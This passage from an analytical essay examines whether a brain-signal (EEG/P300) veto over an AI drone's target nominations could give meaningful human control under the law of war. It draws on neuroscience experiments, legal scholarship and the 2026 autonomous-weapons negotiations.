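As noted earlier, the San Diego volunteers may have glimpsed the planes they failed to report, or the classifier may have picked up early visual activity that never led to a decision.

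Under either explanation, the operator could not confirm what the computer had detected. If the signal fires the gun, the operator could truthfully deny having recognised the person who was shot. The operator may also not know why the signal stopped an attack, but in that case someone can look at the picture again.

### Whether an operator could cancel the response

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) studied whether people can stop a movement after the brain has started preparing it. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the experiment as a game. Volunteers waited about two seconds after a green light, then pressed a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light came on.

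At first, the red light came on at random times. The researchers then trained a computer to recognise the readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG that precedes a voluntary movement, and let it turn on the red light when it predicted a press. People could still cancel the movement if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before it began, but not if the light came later. *Probing for Intentions* discusses earlier work by Matsuhashi and Hallett, who put this point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the movement.

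*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* cites the 2016 experiment in warning against using the brain's preparation for a movement to trigger a critical action. Such a system would save time but take away the person's chance to reconsider. The point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next, and a computer may be unable to tell when a person has passed it.

This warning fits a weapon that detects a soldier's intention to pull a trigger, as James Christensen's comments about acting on intent suggested, but it fits Mode B less exactly. The volunteers chose when to move, and the computer detected their preparation before they moved. In Mode B, a picture sets off the response and no movement follows. The soldier cannot undo a P300 that has already occurred, so the time available to stop the shot depends on how long the computer waits before firing, not on the 200-millisecond limit.

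The designers could add a delay to give the soldier time to cancel. Suppose the soldier needs 515 milliseconds to react to the picture and another 515 to realise that the reaction was a mistake and press "cancel". A command ready at 520 milliseconds would have to wait until at least 1,030 to allow for a typical cancellation, and longer to allow for slow ones. An ordinary button press would have fired the gun about half a second earlier. The delay would therefore remove the speed that was the purpose of a reactive weapon.

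A brain signal that only stops attacks doesn't face the same trade-off. If the operator responds to a real launcher by mistake, the system can hold the target for review and put it back on the list later. The launcher may drive away in the meantime, which could be a serious military loss, but no one is shot because of a reaction the operator couldn't correct. Under the confirmation rule, the response helps release the weapon, so the system would need a delay before firing.

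### How much time operators have now

In published accounts of AI-supported targeting, people spend seconds or minutes on each nomination. In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Abraham (2024) reported on an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the article, the officers also knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine targets independently.

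Maven is a US military system that uses AI to find possible targets. Manson (2024) reported in the Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* that one operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

Both figures come from what people told journalists, not from timed observations, and they describe particular operators rather than a general standard. They are still far longer than the half second a brain signal could save, which is 2.5% of 20 seconds and about 1% of 45 seconds. At 20 seconds each, the forty nominations in the drone case would take more than 13 minutes, and saving half a second on each would shorten that by 20 seconds.

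Showing the pictures at five a second would save almost all of the 13 minutes, with or without electrodes, because reviewers would have almost no time to check each picture. An armed force might want to save that time if nominations arrived faster than people could review them. But it could instead add reviewers, or send each one fewer nominations, without cutting the time for each decision.

Saving half a second could matter more when a weapon is used to defend against something very fast. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second covers 500 metres in that time. But an operator with only a second or two would still need to recognise the object, and the electrodes do not speed up recognition.

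Faster viewing would also not help catch some of the mistakes possible in the Lavender case. The system reportedly selected people by analysing surveillance data, so a mistake might lie in a phone record or a wrongly matched identity, which a photograph of the person or the house would not reveal.

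## Whether such a veto would count as human control

Even if the detector caught nearly every wrong nomination, it would be doubtful whether a person controlled the drone's attacks. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns whether people have what is usually called *meaningful human control*, the proposed requirement that they keep enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force.

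### What the main accounts ask for

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. They warn that it could become a platitude if nobody defines it. They derive three requirements from advocates' statements and existing military practice. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the attack is lawful. Finally, designers must have tested the weapon, and operators must be trained to control it effectively.

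A short decision time alone doesn't violate these requirements. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy jet beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, which also guide the missile, but Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful human control. That pilot, however, decides to fire. Under the objection rule, where a brain response stops an attack, the drone operator makes no decision about most of the forty objects. Those attacks go ahead because the computer detected no such response in the recording.

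The second requirement is hard to meet when the operator has only a cropped picture and a fifth of a second. The third looks easier to meet, because an armed force can test a detector and train its operators, but accuracy varies between sessions, so one successful test wouldn't be enough.

Roff and Moyes (2021) argue that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not exercise human control. A response that the operator never chose to make seems even less like control. They also ask whether control should apply to the technology or to the wider situation of its use. The group Article 36 wants human control over "individual attacks", which in the drone case would mean forty separate judgements.

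Sharkey ranks five levels of human control. At the highest, a person deliberates about a target before starting an attack. At the second, a person chooses from a list of targets that a program supplies. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program also selects the target, but the attack proceeds unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. At the lowest, no person is involved. Sharkey rejects the fourth level because a short veto window encourages automation bias and leaves the person no room to doubt the program's choice.

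The objection rule belongs at the fourth level, with a window of about half a second for objecting. The confirmation rule, which requires a brain response before an attack can go ahead, looks more like the third level, except that the operator hasn't chosen to give the approval.

A defender of the EEG veto could cite Baker and colleagues' experiment to argue that automation bias affects button presses more than brain responses. This is a fair objection to applying Sharkey's first reason to EEG without further evidence. It doesn't answer the second reason, because the system gives the operator no way to express doubt or ask for more time.

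Some accounts require different levels of human control for different weapons and uses. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its tasks, and the "then" part sets the kind of human control the law should require. For example, such a rule could allow a brief veto for a ship shooting at incoming missiles but require a person to choose each target when a drone attacks vehicles near farms.

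Amoroso and Tamburrini want these rules to preserve three things: a human fail-safe against the machine's errors, someone who can be held accountable, and moral agency in the decision to use force. Of the three, a brain-signal veto is most likely to provide the fail-safe. It does little for accountability, because an operator can hardly be held responsible for a missing brain response. It does even less for moral agency, because neither a P300 nor its absence is a decision that an attack is justified.

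The International Committee of the Red Cross gives a more practical test in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, under which a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so. The electrodes provide a mechanism and may save a little time, but they don't make the operator any more aware of whether the trailer belongs to a farm or whether people are sleeping beside it.

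### Koecke's case against Mode B

Koecke has worked out how the law might apply to a weapon that reads brain responses. The argument concerns Mode B, in which a soldier's brain response to a picture fires a gun, but several of its steps also matter for a veto.

It starts from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires member states to review new weapons and means of warfare. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Koecke notes that this duty arguably binds all states as customary law. In the review, a state assesses whether the weapon can comply with the law in its normal or expected use, so a weapon can fail even if some attacks with it would be lawful.

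In Mode B, the gun can't fire without a signal from the soldier's brain, so Koecke treats the soldier as part of the weapon system. The review therefore covers the soldier, the implant, the computer, the vehicle and the gun together. The soldier does not become a mere instrument and is still a combatant with a combatant's duties.

The targeting rule of *distinction* forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Mode A is compatible with both rules because a soldier who fires by deliberately imagining a button press can apply them as well as any other soldier. In Mode B, the soldier can't foresee or control whether seeing a particular thing will fire the gun.

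Koecke describes a test that might solve the problem. In a simulation, a soldier's brain responses select targets, and the soldier then reviews the same scenes consciously. If the two sets of choices nearly always agreed, the soldier might not need control over each shot. Koecke calls this an out-of-the-loop standard because it relies on control before the operation.

Koecke rejects it on the basis of Article 57, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions and constant care to spare civilians. The duty of constant care lasts throughout an operation, so an armed force can't meet it with a test beforehand. Koecke also considers letting the same soldier decide consciously an obvious precaution. On this view, Mode B can at best do as well as Mode A, so choosing Mode B creates an avoidable risk.

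An armed force might reply that it needs the speed. Koecke answers that a ban would slow both sides equally, so neither would be at a disadvantage. Koecke also argues that an armed force can't cite the speed of the fighting as its reason for using Mode B if its own use of Mode B sped up the fighting.

The first answer is weaker because Koecke accepts that fast computer-based weapons might remain lawful, so an enemy could still act faster than a soldier can deliberate. The second is more persuasive, and it applies equally to the drone case, because an armed force that buys software able to nominate forty vehicles in seconds has created much of the time pressure itself.

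Koecke then applies an on-the-loop standard, with three elements taken from a comparative study by Jonathan Kwik:

- *Awareness* means that the soldier knows the mission and how the system works, including the situations in which their own brain responses tend to be wrong.
- *Weaponeering* means choosing whether this weapon suits the situation.
- *Context control* means supervising the weapon during use, adjusting its settings and being able to abort an attack.

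Mode B can satisfy the first two. Soldiers can use simulations to learn when their responses are unreliable, and they can leave the system off in those conditions. Mode B also satisfies part of the third, since a soldier could, for example, limit how many people the gun may shoot in a given time. But the soldier can't cancel a particular shot. Koecke concludes that this makes the outcome too unpredictable for the weapon to comply with distinction and proportionality, and that Mode B is unlawful from the outset.

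Koecke acknowledges that this is a far-reaching interpretation. Other lawyers might say that precautions belong to the assessment of each attack, not to the review of a weapon. An armed force could then lawfully develop Mode B but would have to take constant care when using it. Koecke's argument also relies on the doubtful claim that the brain signal comes before awareness, but its main point, that there is no chance to cancel the shot, does not depend on that claim.

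### Which steps apply to a signal that only stops attacks

A system that uses the signal to hold fire changes the answers to Koecke's questions, and the answers also depend on the decision rule.

| Question | Mode B | Objection rule | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the weapon need the operator's brain signal to attack? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What selects the target? | The operator's response | The AI, unless a response stops it | The AI and the response together |
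| Can the operator deliberately cancel one attack? | No | Only with a separate control | Only with a separate control and a delay |

The duty to review a new weapon applies in every column. By Koecke's reasoning, the operator is part of the weapon system under the confirmation rule, because the drone can't attack without the operator's response. This is less clear under the objection rule, because the drone can attack without any response. The electrodes and the classifier should still be reviewed, because they help decide which objects the drone attacks.

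In the drone case, compliance with the principle of distinction would depend mainly on the AI. Mode B relies on the soldier's brain to separate fighters from civilians, whereas the drone's software has already done this before the veto. Reviewers would have to judge the software and the veto together, and the good judgement of the person wearing the cap would not be enough to justify approving the system.

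Proportionality is a bigger gap. Suppose the AI correctly identifies a rocket launcher parked beside a farmhouse. Whether an attack would be proportionate depends on how many people are probably inside and how much the launcher matters to the battle. An operator looking for misidentified vehicles would see nothing wrong. The operator could also be instructed to look for bystanders, but a picture of the yard wouldn't show who was in the house or what the launcher was about to be used for.

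Koecke's argument about precautions also applies when the alternative is a button. Button presses were more accurate than the EEG classifier in the armed-person experiment, so an armed force would need a good reason to replace the button with electrodes. But EEG has sometimes picked up search targets that people failed to report, so the claim that a brain response can at best equal a conscious decision is too strong. This evidence supports using electrodes alongside a button, though the gain may be very small.

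Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. If the detector flags the trailer but the operator reports nothing unusual, it is unclear whether this condition is met and whose awareness counts. A commander could argue that a weak electrical signal isn't knowledge, but ignoring a flag would be hard to justify once the armed force has decided that the signal is reliable enough to stop attacks. Installing the detector might therefore create a duty to act on its flags, even when the commander would prefer to continue.

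The objection rule also fits poorly with Additional Protocol I, under which attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and must presume that objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not helping the enemy. The objection rule instead resolves doubt in favor of attacking, since it treats even a blink as permission.

Koecke's last objection, the missing veto, is much weaker here, because an armed force can reverse a mistaken decision to hold fire. However, the on-the-loop standard requires a supervisor who can abort an attack, and an operator can't produce a P300 at will. If the operator learned by radio that a convoy was carrying prisoners, the pictures would look the same as before, so they might not trigger an unusual brain response. The operator would need a button to abort the attack, and the button would meet Koecke's standard rather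 than the brain signal.

### Whether the law requires reasoning in words

The legal scholar Gregor Noll goes further than Koecke, who reports him as arguing that a combatant can judge proportionality only through an inner debate that uses language and reason. A subconscious response involves no such debate, so a soldier who relies on such responses isn't applying the law of war, however good the results. If Noll is right, greater accuracy could not make Mode B lawful.

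Koecke replies that soldiers in combat don't debate with themselves in words either. The official commentary on the treaty allows a fairly broad margin of judgement and describes proportionality as a matter of common sense and good faith. Koecke therefore doesn't rule out that a person could make such an estimate subconsciously. The problem in Mode B is that the soldier can't guide, predict or cancel the result.

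This reply seems right about what soldiers do under fire, but it doesn't fully answer Noll. An experienced soldier who reacts without words can often explain the decision afterwards and change the next one in response to criticism, whereas a P300 signal contains no reasons. Koecke partly concedes this later by linking the power to veto with Noll's idea that a person applies the law by examining a decision before acting on it.

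Noll's objection applies differently to a signal that stops attacks. The proportionality rule limits attacks and doesn't require anyone to deliberate before holding fire, so a brain response that spares the farm trailer doesn't break the rule even if no reasoning lies behind it. The problem is with attacks that go ahead. If the AI nominated the target and the operator merely failed to react, nobody has weighed the harm to civilians, unless a commander did so before the drone took off.

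### Enemark's ethical objections

Enemark thinks two ethical problems outweigh the benefit of faster intervention. The first is the risk to captured pilots who have implants. An enemy who captures a pilot must normally stop treating the pilot as a target. But if an implant could still summon a drone strike, the captors might see the pilot as a continuing threat and kill the pilot or forcibly remove the device. They might also harm captured pilots whom they only suspected of having one.

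The second drawback is a loss of moral agency. Enemark imagines the drone's AI sending information directly into the pilot's brain, so that the pilot begins to feel "at one" with the machine. Overriding it might then stop making sense to the pilot. Enemark cites Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare such a soldier to a minotaur, a creature with a human body and a nonhuman head.

Neither drawback applies directly to the drone case, because the operator can take off the electrode cap and information flows only from the brain to the computer. Enemark's general discussion of control contains a stronger objection to the veto. People overwhelmed by a fast-moving system may trust it because they have no realistic alternative, and Enemark argues that such forced trust undermines their responsibility for what the system does. An operator watching five pictures a second is in much the same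 position, even if the cap works.

Enemark also reports the opposite argument, from Katrine Nørgaard and Michael Linden-Vørnle, that brain-computer interfaces could keep a human in the loop to apply legal and ethical judgement. That might be true of an interface that transmitted a person's considered decision, but it is harder to believe of one that detects a reaction to a picture.

### The case for an imperfect check

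A supporter of the veto can set most of this aside and argue that it should not be rejected just because it falls short of an ideal. If an armed force is going to use the drone anyway, and nobody would otherwise review its nominations, then adding electrodes under the objection rule can only take objects off the list. That may save some people, and it cannot lead the drone to attack anyone it would otherwise have spared.

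The logic is sound if everything else stays the same. The military drawback is that the system will also spare real launchers, which may go on to kill people. That is a reason to choose the threshold carefully, but it doesn't show that the check is worthless.

The out-of-the-loop standard also supports the veto. Koecke says that most scholars reject this standard, but some hold that control during a weapon's design and testing can be enough. On that view, reviewers should ask how often the drone attacks the wrong things, and a veto that lowers this rate counts in the drone's favour. But a second AI that removed the same number of mistakes would count just as much, so the electrodes would be valuable as a filter and not because they kept a human in control.

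Testing would also have to be demanding. Suppose that an armed force wants to be 95% confident that the veto misses fewer than one wrong nomination in twenty. If it tests the system on pictures with known answers, the operator and the detector must catch 59 wrong nominations in a row, because

$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.05$$

Such a test takes about four minutes at five pictures a second with one known error in every twenty pictures, so an operator could repeat it before each shift. But a veto that catches 99% of wrong nominations would pass only about 55% of the time. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 would have to block about 70% of legitimate attacks to reach 99%. The test would also cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody had thought to include.

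Commanders can also set limits in advance. Enemark mentions limits on how long a weapon operates, where it can go and what types of target it can attack. A commander might allow the drone to attack only on a stretch of road that civilians have left, and only for the next hour. The commander has time to think about such limits, and they still work if the operator blinks. Together with a well-tested AI, they might provide enough control under the more permissive standards. The electrodes would then be an extra precaution against errors that the limits didn't prevent.

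### What the check might replace

The argument for an extra check assumes that the alternative is no check at all, but an armed force might introduce electrodes to replace a slower review of each target. Suppose that a ten-second review catches 80 of every 100 wrong nominations and misses 20. The detector in the earlier worked example, with an AUC of 0.90 and a threshold that blocks 5% of legitimate attacks, would miss 43.

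| Checks on 100 wrong nominations | Wrong attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| EEG veto only | 43 |
| Ten-second review only | 20 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 9 |

The veto does better than the option in the first row but worse than the one in the third. An armed force that replaced the review with the brain-signal veto would more than double its wrong attacks, from 20 to 43. If the faster process also led it to handle twice as many nominations, the number would rise to 86, all of which would still have passed a check involving a human.

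Experience with air defence gives some reason to worry. Operators of the US Patriot system could override it, but in past incidents they failed to do so when it identified friendly aircraft as enemies, and the aircraft were lost. Enemark suggests that excessive trust in the machine probably contributed. Drone Wars' *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that years of using air defence systems have helped make a reduced human role seem normal. Roff and Moyes ask how far current practice should shape expectations for future weapons, given that human control is already limited in some existing systems.

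Brain monitoring could even be a reason to give the AI more control. Enemark cites a BBC report on plans for the Tempest, a fighter jet under development for the Royal Air Force. Sensors in the helmet would monitor the pilot's brain signals, and the AI could take over if the pilot lost consciousness or seemed overwhelmed. That may be sensible for keeping the aircraft in the air. But if the same principle applied to targeting, the AI could continue alone when the operator showed signs of not keeping up, whereas a veto system should stop at that point.

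Reviewers should therefore compare the veto with the best check an armed force could reasonably use, although none of this proves that the force would make the exchange. Koecke's argument about precautions leads to the same comparison.

### The rules in December 2026

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, although the general law of war applies to them. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose 128 member states make decisions by consensus.

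On September 4, 2026, the convention's group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the group described such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

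The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide later whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

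Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker during the final night. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the reference. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

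A 2023 US Defense Department directive, which Enemark quotes, instead says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons that an operator supervises must be designed to let the operator intervene and end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. British policy similarly calls for human involvement appropriate to the context.

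A brain-signal veto would have trouble meeting the American standard by itself, because a P300 isn't a judgement. But the directive refers to commanders as well as operators. An armed force could argue that the system as a whole complied because the commander exercised the necessary judgement when deciding where and when to send the drone, and the operator also had an ordinary abort button.

The experts' definition doesn't mention neurotechnology or brain signals, and neither do the parts of the US directive that Enemark quotes. But EJIL: Talk! points out that the definition's phrase "operating together" is looser than the wording of earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. Sensors and software that merely contribute to targeting might therefore count as part of the weapon and need a legal review. On this reading, an electrode cap and its classifier would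 probably qualify.

Whether a brain response counts as "intervention" is harder to settle. Under the objection rule, the drone attacks when the operator doesn't respond, so it can attack without intervention and falls within the definition. Under the confirmation rule, every attack requires a response from the operator's brain. A government could therefore claim that a human intervenes each time and that the drone isn't an autonomous weapon. Adding electrodes might then exempt the drone from any new rules, even though the operator never deliberately approved an attack. The drafters could prevent this by specifying that an intervention must be a deliberate act.
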